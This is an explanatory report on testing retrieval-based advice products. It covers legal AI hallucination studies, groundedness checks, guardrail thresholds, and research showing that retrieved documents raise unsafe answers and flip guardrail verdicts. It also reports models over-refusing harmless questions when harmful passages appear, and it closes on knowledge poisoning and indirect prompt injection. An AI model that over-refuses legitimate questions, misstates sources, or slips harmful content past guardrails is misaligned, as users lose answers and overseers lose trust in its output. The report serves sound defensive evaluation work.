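| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | Over 17% |

All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4, so retrieval helped, but part of the improvement came from answering fewer questions. Excluding incomplete responses, about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's answers contained a hallucination, as did a little under half of those from each Thomson Reuters product. When the two Thomson Reuters products did answer, they were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances for an error.

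The errors were rarely invented cases. Many came with a genuine citation:

- Westlaw's tool stated that when a lender receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan, this counts as the return of part of the money, and cited a Supreme Court case that held the opposite.
- Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land as if it were in force. The case it cited is the one in which the state's Supreme Court struck the law down.
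- Westlaw's tool attributed to a court a policy on intellectual property in the online game *Second Life*. The court was only describing what the defendant had announced.
- Westlaw's tool quoted a rule from a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist.
- Asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI offered a real case by another judge.

The products show users which documents they retrieved, so Magesh and colleagues could work out likely causes of the errors. An error often had several causes. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations. In one, a search for a doctrine called "moral wrong" returned a definition of "moral turpitude", a different term. The main cause for Westlaw's tool was faulty reasoning, often about documents that seemed relevant, which contributed to 61% of its hallucinations. Agreeing with a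 user's mistake contributed to at most 6% of any product's hallucinations.

Westlaw's tool also sometimes gave a rule from an overruled case without citing that case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software adds citations after writing the answer and leaves out any case that Westlaw marks as bad law. If so, this safeguard against bad citations leaves the rule in the answer but removes the marked citation that would have warned the reader about it.

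### The dispute over the study

Much of the disagreement is about the word "hallucination". After the test, LexisNexis said it did not promise perfection, only that its linked citations were free of hallucination, which in practice means the links lead to real documents. Magesh and colleagues reply that a product could meet this standard by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer. At Thomson Reuters, one executive appeared to use "hallucination" only for invented cases and laws, while another applied it to any plausible but false response. A buyer who hears "hallucination-free" will probably assume the broader meaning, so the researchers' definition seems fairer for judging the advertising.

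The choice of products was more open to criticism. The first version of the study, in May 2024, covered only Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI, because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to Westlaw's tool. The comparison was uneven, since Ask Practical Law AI could not search the case law that many of the questions required. Thomson Reuters granted access after that version appeared, and the team ran the questions on Westlaw's tool within days. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), the university's summary of the study, added the result on 30 May. Westlaw's tool gave about twice as many accurate answers as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated nearly twice as often. Its hallucination rate was more than 34% in the summary and 33% in the journal version, a difference of only a few answers.

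The questions were also harder than those in a typical day's work. Magesh and colleagues accept this and do not present their figures as the error rate in ordinary use. With 202 questions, chance alone could move a figure of 17% by about five points either way. The results still disprove the claim that the products had eliminated hallucinations, as even a much lower rate would have. But a law firm cannot use the study to predict how many of its own searches will go wrong.

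The study's main limitation is now its age. LexisNexis released a new version soon after the test, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that the study predates both LexisNexis's Protégé (January 2025) and the August 2025 version of Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) reports that LexisNexis has also changed its advertising and now speaks of reducing hallucinations. An American lawyer who had defended a faulty filing by quoting the earlier promise was fined $3,500.

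### Later tests of legal products

In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI published a more favourable result in *VLAIR* (2025). Law firms supplied 200 research questions with model answers, and lawyers and law librarians graded the responses without knowing who had written them. Three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) scored 78–81% for accuracy, about the same as ChatGPT with web search (80%), but they beat it by six points on the quality of their sources. On a combined score for accuracy, sources and presentation, the AI products scored 74–78% and practising lawyers without AI scored 69%.

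Several features of the test probably raised the scores. Each question specified which jurisdiction to search, which removed a common cause of error. Average scores were 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction. Vendors could also withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results published. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters are absent from the results. Vals AI discloses that at least one of the companies it tested is also a customer.

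The two market leaders, Westlaw and Lexis+ AI, did badly on a narrower task. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested their tools for surveying the law of all fifty American states, using 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%, where answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool wrongly said "yes" 596 times, often based on laws about a related subject. Lexis+ AI erred the other way, finding only 29% of the provisions that existed. In a smaller check, half of Lexis+ AI's 24 answers changed when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty.

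The comparison was somewhat uneven. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters, so the team had to cut background that it gave the other systems. The team's own system, STARA, scored 83%, which rose to 92% after the team corrected the official answers, which it found were often wrong. It did not fully apply this correction to the commercial products. In a sample it checked, 5 of Westlaw's 47 apparent false positives and 3 of Lexis+ AI's 8 were right, so the published scores for these products are probably somewhat low, though not by enough to change the conclusion about Westlaw.

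Neither test repeats the 2024 study using the market leaders' current research assistants. Other evidence shows that errors continue, but not how often. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* notes that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, apparently the newer version. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender describes asking the Westlaw and Lexis tools about the insanity defence in Missouri and getting a reasonable-sounding answer that cited a case that did not support it.

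Newer models may not solve the problem by themselves. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 drafting tasks. The share of citations that were invented or attached to the wrong case fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.2% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1. These figures exclude real cases cited for the wrong point. Later models may do better, but the trend up to 2025 gives no reason to assume so.

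### How a groundedness check works

A product can check each draft answer against the retrieved text before releasing it. Suppose the council tenant from the earlier example asks about the heating grant, and the search returns the rule for tenants, the amount and the heading about how to apply. The model drafts this answer: "You can get the heating grant if you pay your own heating bills. It is £300 a year. You must apply by 31 March."

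The software first splits the draft into separate claims, usually with a language model. Each claim has to make sense alone, so "It is £300 a year" becomes "The heating grant is £300 a year". Then a model compares each claim with the retrieved chunks and labels it.

| Claim | Retrieved text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants who pay their own heating bills can get the grant | States this rule | Supported |
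| The grant is £300 a year | Gives this amount | Supported |
| The deadline is 31 March | Gives no deadline | Not mentioned |

The labels can then be turned into a score. RAGAS, a common open-source tool, uses the share of claims that the text supports, according to *GSAR* (2026). Here that is two out of three, or 0.67. An average can hide a serious error, because an answer with nine harmless facts and one invented deadline scores 0.9. For advice, it is safer to judge the whole answer by its worst claim.

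The deployer then sets a minimum score. If the minimum is 0.8, the draft fails. Setting it involves the usual tradeoff between sensitivity and specificity, and *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) notes that the choice depends on how much review the deployer can handle.

When a draft fails the check, the product can block it and show a standard message, pass the question to a member of staff, or rewrite the draft. Rewriting is the most convenient for the user, since the software may only need to delete the sentence about the deadline. But it can also remove useful content or introduce a new error, so the product should check the new version too.

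Some products instead use a single classifier, such as Vectara's HHEM, a small model trained to check an answer against its source and return one verdict. This avoids the separate splitting step, but the verdict does not identify the faulty sentence, so it is more useful for blocking or deferring an answer than for rewriting it.

In the example, deleting the deadline raises the score to a perfect 1.0, although the exception for public landlords is still missing.

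### What the error rates mean in practice

In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) tested a model judge on answers to questions with reference text. Of these answers, 35% contained an unsupported or contradicted statement. The judge flagged 82% of the answers with errors (its sensitivity), and 60% of the answers it flagged had an error (its precision). These figures imply that it correctly passed about 71% of the answers without errors (its specificity).

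The table applies those rates to 1,000 answers from that collection and to 1,000 from a better product in which 5% of answers have such an error. This assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same for both products, which a deployer would need to test.

| Of 1,000 answers | 35% have an error | 5% have an error |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers flagged | 287 | 41 |
| Faulty answers missed | 63 | 9 |
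| Good answers flagged | 191 | 279 |
| Good answers released | 459 | 671 |
| Share of flags that are right | 60% | 13% |

For the better product, the check reduces the error rate among released answers from 5% to 1.3%, but it stops 320 answers, of which 279 were fine. If staff review each one, seven out of eight alarms will be false, and reviewers may stop taking them seriously. If the product blocks them, nearly a third of users get no answer. A vendor that quotes only its checker's sensitivity leaves out how many good answers the checker stops.

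### How good current checkers are

Chen and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon, compared six checking methods on their own collection and three others. They report F1, which combines precision and sensitivity and reaches 1 only if both are perfect. No method reached 0.7 on errors that models had made naturally. Every method scored above 0.8 on a collection where a model had been asked to produce errors, and one specially trained checker scored 0.996. That checker scored between 0.66 and 0.67 on natural errors. A vendor's score therefore means little unless the vendor says where the errors in the test came from.

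Long documents made the task harder. The model judge scored 0.71 when the reference text was under 1,000 characters and 0.62 when it was over 5,000. The trained checker fell further, from 0.73 to 0.50. An advice product that passes several long chunks to its model could easily exceed 5,000 characters. The judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, and current models may well do better. But people found the task difficult too. Even after training, individual annotators were right only about 77% of the time, and the team had to combine several opinions on each answer.

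Legal citation checkers look up the cited case instead of relying on text that the product has already retrieved. To test such checkers, Liu and colleagues inserted errors into extracts from real briefs and added some misstatements that models had produced. GPT-5, with tools for searching legal databases and the web, found 84% of the errors, but only 41% of its flags were right. Anthropic's Claude Code with the newer Opus 4.8 model found 63%, and 76% of its flags were right. GPT-5 caught 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misstated holdings, but only 53% of wrong page numbers, largely because free databases often lack page numbers.

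Access to sources also caused false alarms. The test included 132 genuine citations that a direct lookup in CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions, did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as errors and GPT-5 flagged 25%. A checker for any advice product faces the same risk if its collection is incomplete, because a true claim may be missing from it.

Demir tested whether models decline to choose a source when none fits. Each of 5,314 questions gave a passage from a court opinion and several holdings (the points that cases decided), and the model had to pick the holding of the case cited in the passage. In 1,670 questions, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, which made "none of these" the correct answer. Six language models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those questions, though they were mostly cheaper models using little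 or no reasoning, so stronger ones might do better. Jev, a model built to return a probability for each option instead of text, picked a holding in 30% of them, but it also wrongly chose "none of these" in 26% of the questions that did have a right holding. Demir halved the best language model's wrong citations by accepting its answer only when a model of Jev's type agreed and sending the rest for review.

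### Missing exceptions and wrong sources

A groundedness check tests only the claims in an answer, so it can't detect relevant facts that the answer leaves out. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) shows that this kind of scoring rewards models for writing less. The paper used motor racing and weather data, where a complete list of the relevant facts exists. When the score also required models to cover those facts, their ranking reversed.

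Some checkers are told to ignore omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) prints the instructions for a judge in use on AI-written medical notes, which say that information missing from the note is not an error and must not be flagged. The researchers also tried a version that asks the judge to flag significant omissions, such as an allergy or a warning sign that came up in the consultation.

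An advice product could likewise ask its judge whether the retrieved text contains a condition or exception that the answer omits. This might have caught one of the errors in the Stanford study. Ask Practical Law AI stated that people under domestic violence restraining orders can be barred from buying a gun in the Fifth Circuit, a group of southern states. The article it cited went on to explain that the federal appeals court there had found the relevant law unconstitutional. (The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in June 2024, after the test.)

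The same instruction would not help the council tenant, because the exception was never in the retrieved text. For a few high-risk topics, staff could list the points every answer must include, and the judge could check each answer against that list. This is practical for a heating grant but not for all of employment law.

Errors in the source itself are even harder to catch, because a groundedness check only compares the answer with the source. Dates and labels can keep out some unsuitable pages, but not a current, official document that is mistaken. Afane and colleagues took their answer key from a table that lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend six months a year compiling. The table omitted Maryland's programme for unemployed people who start a business. A product that relied on it would answer that Maryland has no such programme and link to a genuine government publication, and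 a groundedness check would pass the answer. The researchers found this and 134 other omissions only by checking the state laws.

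## Blocking harmful questions and answers when documents are in the prompt

A groundedness check would pass an accurate summary of a page about making explosives, because the answer matches its source. A harm guardrail is meant to block that answer. It checks whether the product should deal with a question or release an answer. Researchers have mostly tested language models and harm guardrails on questions without retrieved documents. Adding documents can change how both behave, even when the documents are harmless.

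### Rules, classifiers and prompted models

An input guardrail screens the user's question, and an output guardrail screens the model's answer before the user sees it. Either can use fixed rules, a trained classifier or a general language model with written instructions.

Rules, such as GOV.UK Chat's check for card numbers, take no account of meaning. A rule against the word "overdose" would stop a parent asking what to do after a child has swallowed tablets.

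A trained classifier such as Llama Guard can recognise a harmful request in unfamiliar wording, but it tends to be less reliable on subjects that its training examples did not cover. A prompted model, like the one that checks GOV.UK Chat's answers, needs no training examples, and developers can change one of its rules by editing a sentence. According to *Output guardrails*, GDS expected a specially trained model to be more accurate for GOV.UK Chat, but such a model would have needed a large training set and regular retraining. GDS prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o instead so that it could meet its pilot date, and never finished comparing the two approaches.

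Commercial products often combine several kinds of guardrail. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells a set that deployers can switch on separately. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists an exact-word filter, a filter that can block or mask personal data, and filters for hate, insults, sexual content, violence and misconduct. Deployers can also define topics that the product should refuse to discuss.

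AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes a check on the question followed by a check on the answer. If the question fails, the user receives a preset message and the software discards any answer from the model. If the question passes, the software checks the answer and then releases it, masks part of it or replaces it with a preset message. GDS considered telling users which rule an answer had broken, but started with one general message. A general message is simpler to build, but it gives a user with a legitimate question no hint about how to rephrase it.

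### The threshold and the cost of blocking

Many guardrails return a score or a risk level, and the deployer chooses the level at which the software blocks something. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) shows how much this choice matters, although it tested guardrails for AI agents that carry out tasks, not for advice products. When one guardrail blocked only actions it rated at level 4, 19.6% of attacks succeeded and it stopped 3.6% of harmless tasks. When it blocked actions rated level 2 or higher, 3.2% of attacks succeeded, but it stopped 14.6% of harmless tasks.

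Whether the stricter setting is worth it depends on how common harmful questions are. Suppose an advice product had the same error rates and 10 of every 1,000 questions were harmful.

| Of 1,000 questions | Block at level 4 | Block from level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions stopped, of 10 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Harmless questions blocked, of 990 | 35 | 144 |

The stricter setting turns away about 66 more legitimate users for each additional harmful question it stops. This may be acceptable if the harm is a death, but not if it is an insult. A deployer should therefore set the threshold separately for each kind of harm, which AWS's filters allow.

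*PGuard* (2026) reports that versions of its guardrail blocked an average of 3.7–5.1% of questions and 2.3–2.8% of answers in real, harmless text traffic. A product that ran both checks could block 6–8% of its legitimate users if the two checks rarely blocked the same person. PGuard's versions blocked between 6% and 15% of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, while two competing guardrails blocked 17% and 22%.

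Advice products probably receive more questions that are hard to classify as harmful or harmless than general chatbots do. People ask about domestic abuse, maximum doses and crimes they are accused of, often in the same words that someone with bad intentions would use. A guardrail with a low false-alarm rate on general traffic may therefore have a higher one on a legal helpline.

A product can also try to repair a flagged answer. Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026), in *RAIL Guard*, compared ways of repairing 426 answers that had failed their company's own scoring tool. Discarding each answer and asking the model again, up to three times, produced a passing answer in 49% of cases. When a separate safety-tuned model rewrote the answers using the tool's comments, 97% passed, but a model judge rated the rewritten answers 22% less useful. The same tool supplied the comments and scored the results,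 so the 97% pass rate mainly shows that rewriting can satisfy the tool. Few of the original failures concerned harm, since under 1% of all the answers tested had failed on safety.

### Unsafe answers with harmless documents

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, tested whether retrieval changes how models respond to harmful questions. They gave eleven models 5,592 questions from nine existing collections, covering 16 kinds of harm, from malware to misinformation. Each model answered the questions with and without passages from Wikipedia. For the answers with passages, they used a keyword search to pick five passages per question from about 20 million, and instructed the model to use only those passages. They used Llama Guard 2, a later version of Llama Guard, to classify whether each answer was unsafe.

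Eight of the eleven models gave far more unsafe answers with retrieval. For Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, the share of answers that were unsafe rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Its unsafe answers fell into 7 of the 16 categories without documents and all 16 with them. Letting the models also use their own knowledge made almost no difference.

Some Wikipedia passages contained harmful answers, for example in articles on well-known malware. An and colleagues counted a set of five passages as unsafe if at least one contained a harmful answer to the question. Only 5.3% of the sets were unsafe, and most models gave more unsafe answers with the other 94.7% than without documents.

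| Model | Unsafe answers, no documents | With harmless documents | With a harmful passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

The study also reports that 81.8% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers came with harmless documents. This could give the impression that harmless documents were the more dangerous kind, but the figure mostly reflects how common they were. About 5,296 of the questions retrieved only harmless passages, and 7.9% of those questions, or about 418, led to unsafe answers. The other 296 or so retrieved a harmful passage, and 31.5% of them, or about 93, led to unsafe answers. The share that came with harmless documents is therefore

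(0.947 × 0.079) / (0.947 × 0.079 + 0.053 × 0.315) = 0.0748 / 0.0915 = 81.8%.

An unsafe answer was four times as likely when the retrieved set included a harmful passage, but sets without one were 18 times as common. The comparison between 7.9% and 0.3% is more useful for judging the effect of harmless documents. The same figures suggest that removing harmful passages from the collection would have made little difference. If the questions that retrieved them had led to unsafe answers at the same rate as the rest, Llama-3-8B's overall rate would have fallen only from 9.2% to 7.9%.

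Two features of the method may have exaggerated the effect. An and colleagues counted a passage as harmful only if two model judges agreed, so any harmful passage that one judge missed counted as harmless. They then reviewed the flagged passages by hand to remove false alarms. The second feature is the use of Llama Guard 2 as a judge. *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of 18 guardrail models, found that Llama Guard 2 wrongly flagged safe content far more often than it missed unsafe content. Such a judge has more to flag in an answer that discusses a dangerous subject than in a refusal. Some of the increase may therefore be false alarms, although Llama Guard 2 agreed with another judge on 85% of cases. These problems would need to be severe to account for a rise from 0.3% to 7.9%.

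### Why documents might weaken refusals

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that models gave when the retrieved documents were harmless. They found that models sometimes put the retrieved information to a different use. In one case, a model wrote a misleading speech using passages that explained climate change denial and how to counter it. Models also added information from their training, despite the instruction to use only the documents. One of Llama-3-8B's long answers took only one point from the retrieved text.

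An and colleagues suspect that safety training does not carry over well to retrieval. Developers mostly train models to refuse harmful questions that arrive without documents. A request to answer from five passages looks more like a summarising task, which the safety training did not cover. Once the model starts to answer, it also draws on information from its training data to be helpful. Consistent with this explanation, a single passage changed the models' behaviour, and unsafe answers became more likely as the number of passages grew. But the researchers did not test the mechanism directly, and they call for research into the models' internal workings.

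A model can also seem safe because it is bad at using documents. Gemma-7B appeared unaffected by retrieval, but it also declined 22% of harmless questions whose answers were in the retrieved passages. It was often failing to find information rather than refusing to give it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the documents well, answering 78% of the same harmless questions correctly, more than any other model. Yet its rate of unsafe answers rose only from 0.3% to 0.7% with harmless documents, so retrieval need not weaken a model's refusals much. GPT-4o, the other commercial model in the study, was far more affected.

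All eleven models date from 2024 or earlier, so their rates don't predict how a current product will perform. They are still a reason to test the product with its documents in place.

### A newer test with four document conditions

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) asked each harmful question under four conditions: with no documents, with a Wikipedia article that contained at least part of the answer, with articles on the same topic that did not answer it, and with articles on unrelated subjects such as birds. A model checked that the articles in the third condition lacked the answer. The researchers tested a balanced selection of 346 of the 987 published questions on five open-weight models. A response counted as unsafe if at least two of three guardrail models flagged it.

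All five models gave the most unsafe responses when the article contained the answer and the fewest when it was unrelated. When the article was on topic but didn't contain the answer, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Ministral 3 gave unsafe responses at about the same rate as without documents, or a lower one. Phi-4's rate was slightly higher than without documents, though still very low, and Qwen 2.5's was clearly higher.

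The researchers also measured how often a response contained the particular harmful information that the question asked for.

| Model | No documents | Article with the answer | On topic, without the answer | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
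| Qwen 2.5 | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

These figures are higher than the rates of unsafe responses, partly because the judges rated many descriptions of historical events and non-violent crimes as safe. On-topic articles barely changed how often Qwen gave the expected information, so its additional unsafe responses probably contained other harmful material. One of them included a list of steps after a statement that the documents lacked the information. Qwen had refused the same question when the prompt contained no documents. This matches An and colleagues' observation that models add information from their training.

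The results for unrelated articles suggest that a longer prompt does not by itself weaken refusals. But models often declined only because the articles did not cover the subject, so the results are not good evidence of safety. For example, when Phi-4 had no documents, it refused one question as dangerous and suggested where to seek help, but when it was given articles about gardening, it declined the same question because they contained nothing relevant. A refusal based on missing information may disappear once someone adds a relevant document to the knowledge base.

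### Comparing the two studies

Both studies found that documents containing a harmful answer greatly increase unsafe answers, by an amount that depends on the model. Both also conclude that testing a model's safety without documents cannot show how it will behave with them. Such a test can still help in choosing a model, since the safest models without documents were mostly among the safest with them. One exception was Qwen, which ranked third of five without documents and last with on-topic articles.

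The two studies differ on the effect of harmless documents about the subject of the question. In the earlier study, these documents increased unsafe answers for nine of eleven models, counting Claude's small rise. In the newer study, the increase was clear only for Qwen. Newer models may be more robust, but the studies' methods also differ. Indira Saravanan and Fraser checked more strictly that the on-topic documents lacked the answer. They also left out requests to write harmful content, such as a misleading speech, which a model can fulfil from memory. Nobody has yet run the same models on both sets of questions to separate these explanations.

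The newer study tested no commercial models because its questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. Many advice products use commercial models, so the older study's results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o are still the most relevant. Both studies tested models without separate guardrails. A product that has them should do better, but how much better depends on the guardrails.

Wikipedia is also a poor stand-in for many knowledge bases. A council's housing guidance is unlikely to explain how to make a weapon. Hospital documents are more of a concern because they might well describe overdoses for clinicians. When an article contained the answer, Ministral and Qwen gave more harmful responses about suicide and self-harm, while the other three models remained relatively safe.

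Neither study measured the harm of bad advice. An and colleagues' categories include unauthorised practice of law, tailored financial advice and unauthorised medical advice. A legal product that adopted the list unchanged would block much of what it was built to do. An and colleagues accept that legal answers drawn from a collection of statutes might not count as a violation. Indira Saravanan and Fraser excluded specialised advice because it is often poorly defined and what counts as such advice depends heavily on context. Deployers therefore have to define this category themselves, specifying which advice the product may give and to whom.

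### Disagreement among the judges

The three judges in *RAG-Safety-Bench* often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.66 between Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, a guardrail from the Allen Institute for AI. Google's ShieldGemma agreed less with the other two, with kappas of 0.47 and 0.48.

The three models differed more on some topics than they did overall. Llama Guard flagged 14% of all responses, ShieldGemma 17% and WildGuard 20%. For chemical weapons, ShieldGemma flagged 33%, against 16% and 19% for the others. For fraud, Llama Guard flagged 15% and WildGuard 16%, but ShieldGemma flagged only 0.2%, probably because its four policies cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual material, and fraud does not fit easily under any of them. *TRACE* found that ShieldGemma models flag far too much safe content, in contrast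 to this low rate for fraud.

A deployer should therefore ask how a guardrail performs on each kind of harm that matters to its users, since a single overall score can hide a gap like this. The disagreement between judges is less damaging to the study's main comparison, because the differences between the four document conditions were generally similar across judges even though the absolute rates were not.

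### Harmful passages and legitimate questions

Harmful text among the documents can also make a model refuse a legitimate question. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) tested this in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* by pairing harmless and harmful questions with different mixtures of harmless and harmful passages. In one example, a user asks how clinicians evaluate chest pain, and one of the three passages is about a fake medical certificate.

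Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions, and Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%. Llama seldom refused when all the passages in the prompt were harmless, but refused more often as the number of harmful ones grew. It was most likely to refuse questions about chemistry, followed by medicine and law. The researchers deliberately put harmful text in most of the prompts, so these rates do not describe ordinary use. They still suggest that one harmful passage can stop a patient from getting an answer, and that the risk varies greatly between models.

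Maskey and colleagues reduced Llama's refusals to 4.3% and Qwen's to zero by adjusting the models' internal calculations during text generation. They chose the settings using some of the test questions, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which companies that rent a commercial model usually don't have. If the product can identify the harmful passage, removing it before it reaches the model is more practical.

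### What happens when the filter reads the documents

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guardrail models on 6,795 harmful questions. Each model judged every question twice, first alone and then with five retrieved Wikipedia passages. Three were versions of Llama Guard, and two were OpenAI's open gpt-oss models instructed to act as guardrails. The passages were generally harmless, so they should not have changed the verdict on the question.

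The flip rate is the share of cases in which the verdict changes:

flip rate = cases with different verdicts / all cases.

The flip rate is easy to calculate on a product's own logs because it doesn't require knowing which verdict is correct. But a low flip rate does not mean that a guardrail is accurate, since one that labelled everything "safe" would have a flip rate of zero.

On average, 10.9% of the judgments on questions flipped, ranging from 3% to 24% across the five models. All the questions were harmful, so the team could tell which flips were mistakes. On average, 72% of the flips went from right to wrong, and the share of harmful questions that the guardrails missed rose by 7.3 percentage points. Llama Guard 4 had the highest flip rate, and about 90% of its flips went from right to wrong.

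To test output guardrails, She and colleagues collected 54,179 answers from eight language models. Each guardrail judged the same answer with and without the retrieved passages, and on average 8.4% of judgments flipped. The answers had no labels, so the researchers checked 150 flips by hand and found that 64% went from right to wrong. This sample is small, and the share varied from 33% for Llama Guard 3 to 80% for Llama Guard 4.

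The team repeated the test with 1,569 harmless questions. About 14% of the judgments flipped, but only a third of the flips were from right to wrong, and the rest corrected false alarms. Harmless encyclopedia text apparently pushes an input guardrail towards "safe", much as a looser threshold would, so the guardrail raises fewer false alarms but misses more harmful questions. But the deployer has not chosen this change, and its size depends on the guardrail. The pattern was less clear for output guardrails. Of 200 flips the researchers checked across harmful and harmless questions, 46.5% went from "safe" to "unsafe".

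One passage was enough to cause many of the flips, and adding more passages caused few others. Unrelated passages caused fewer flips in most guardrails, though Llama Guard 4 flipped more often on questions when the text was unrelated. A different search method reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

Asking the larger gpt-oss model to reason for longer lowered its flip rate by only about 0.5 points for questions and 1.5 for answers. An instruction to ignore the documents slightly reduced flips in three of the five input guardrails and all five output guardrails, but it increased the share of flips that were mistakes in four of the five input guardrails.

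### Choosing what each check receives

A deployer can keep retrieved documents from changing the guardrail's verdict by not sending them to the guardrail. She and colleagues did this in the first half of each comparison, where they gave the guardrail only the question, or the question and the answer. The guardrail still makes its usual mistakes without the documents. Removing the documents in software is more dependable than telling a model to ignore them.

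AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* describes how to keep retrieved documents out of a guardrail's check. The developer puts markers around the user's question, and the guardrail skips everything outside them, which is also faster and cheaper. Without markers, AWS's content filters read the complete prompt, including any retrieved passages, so a deployer who wants the narrower check has to add them. *RAG Makes Guardrails Unsafe?* did not test AWS's guardrails, so how often added documents change their verdicts is unknown. GOV.UK Chat also appears to keep its documents out of these checks. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* describes one check on the user's question and another on the finished answer, and doesn't mention retrieved text in either.

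The model that writes the answer still receives the documents when they are hidden from the filter. If the documents make it more likely to answer a harmful question, either the input guardrail has to block the question or the output guardrail has to block the answer. The output guardrail should check the question and answer together, because a short answer such as "yes, up to eight a day" means little on its own.

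AWS justifies not filtering search results by saying that they come from trusted sources. This is reasonable for a collection that staff control closely, but much less so for web pages or documents that users upload. A harm filter applied only to the question cannot detect text that an attacker has planted in a document, so the product needs a separate check.

A groundedness check needs the documents because it compares the answer with them. AWS's contextual grounding check, for example, requires the source text, the question and the answer (*Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*). The product should therefore assemble a different input for each check.

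| Check | User's question | Retrieved text | Draft answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, on the question | Yes | No | No |
| Harm, on the answer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Groundedness | Yes | Yes | Yes |

This limits how far a deployer can combine checks to save time. GOV.UK Chat can check all its output rules in one call as long as none of them needs the documents. If GDS added a groundedness rule, that call would have to include the retrieved text, and the model would also have the text in its prompt when it applied the rules on harm. Checking groundedness separately would avoid this, but it would add a model call before the user gets an answer.

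The two checks also need separate thresholds. AWS suggests a starting groundedness threshold of 0.7 for conversational products, and a higher threshold blocks more answers. It also warns that the same answer can receive different scores in its two service tiers, so a deployer that changes tier should retest its thresholds on its own data.

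## Protecting the system from hostile text and leaks in its documents

Retrieval lets people outside the deployer's team influence what the model reads. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved passages as one stream of text. Models are trained to give the developer's instructions priority, but none reliably distinguishes text it should follow from text it should only read. Anyone who can get a document into the search results can therefore try to steer the answer.

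Retrieval also raises a problem of permission, because the retriever often runs under the product's own account, which may open files that a particular user may not. Suppose a housing charity keeps its guidance and its clients' case files in one collection. An adviser asks about eviction for rent arrears, and the closest match is a confidential file from another office. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, point out that search ranks documents by relevance, which is unrelated to permission. In their definition, a secure system uses document d for user u and question q only if

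relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit,

where θ is the minimum relevance and P is the access policy. Ordinary retrieval tests only the first condition.

### Planted documents, hidden instructions and misdirected files

An attacker who can add or edit documents can plant a false one. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives the example of a medical system that answers "syphilis" when the right answer is AIDS. A groundedness check would pass that answer because a retrieved document supports it, just as it would pass an answer based on an outdated page.

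A few planted documents can be enough to control a system's answers. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, ran nine published attacks on collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts, with five planted texts for each targeted question. The system gave the attacker's chosen response to 69–100% of those questions. For four of the attacks, that response was a refusal to answer. The conditions favoured the attacker, since users asked exactly the question the attacker had prepared for. The system also passed only five texts to the model, so the planted ones could fill all five places.

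Planted text can also contain instructions, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. The attacker may not need access to the knowledge base if the product reads emails or uploaded files, because strangers can send these.

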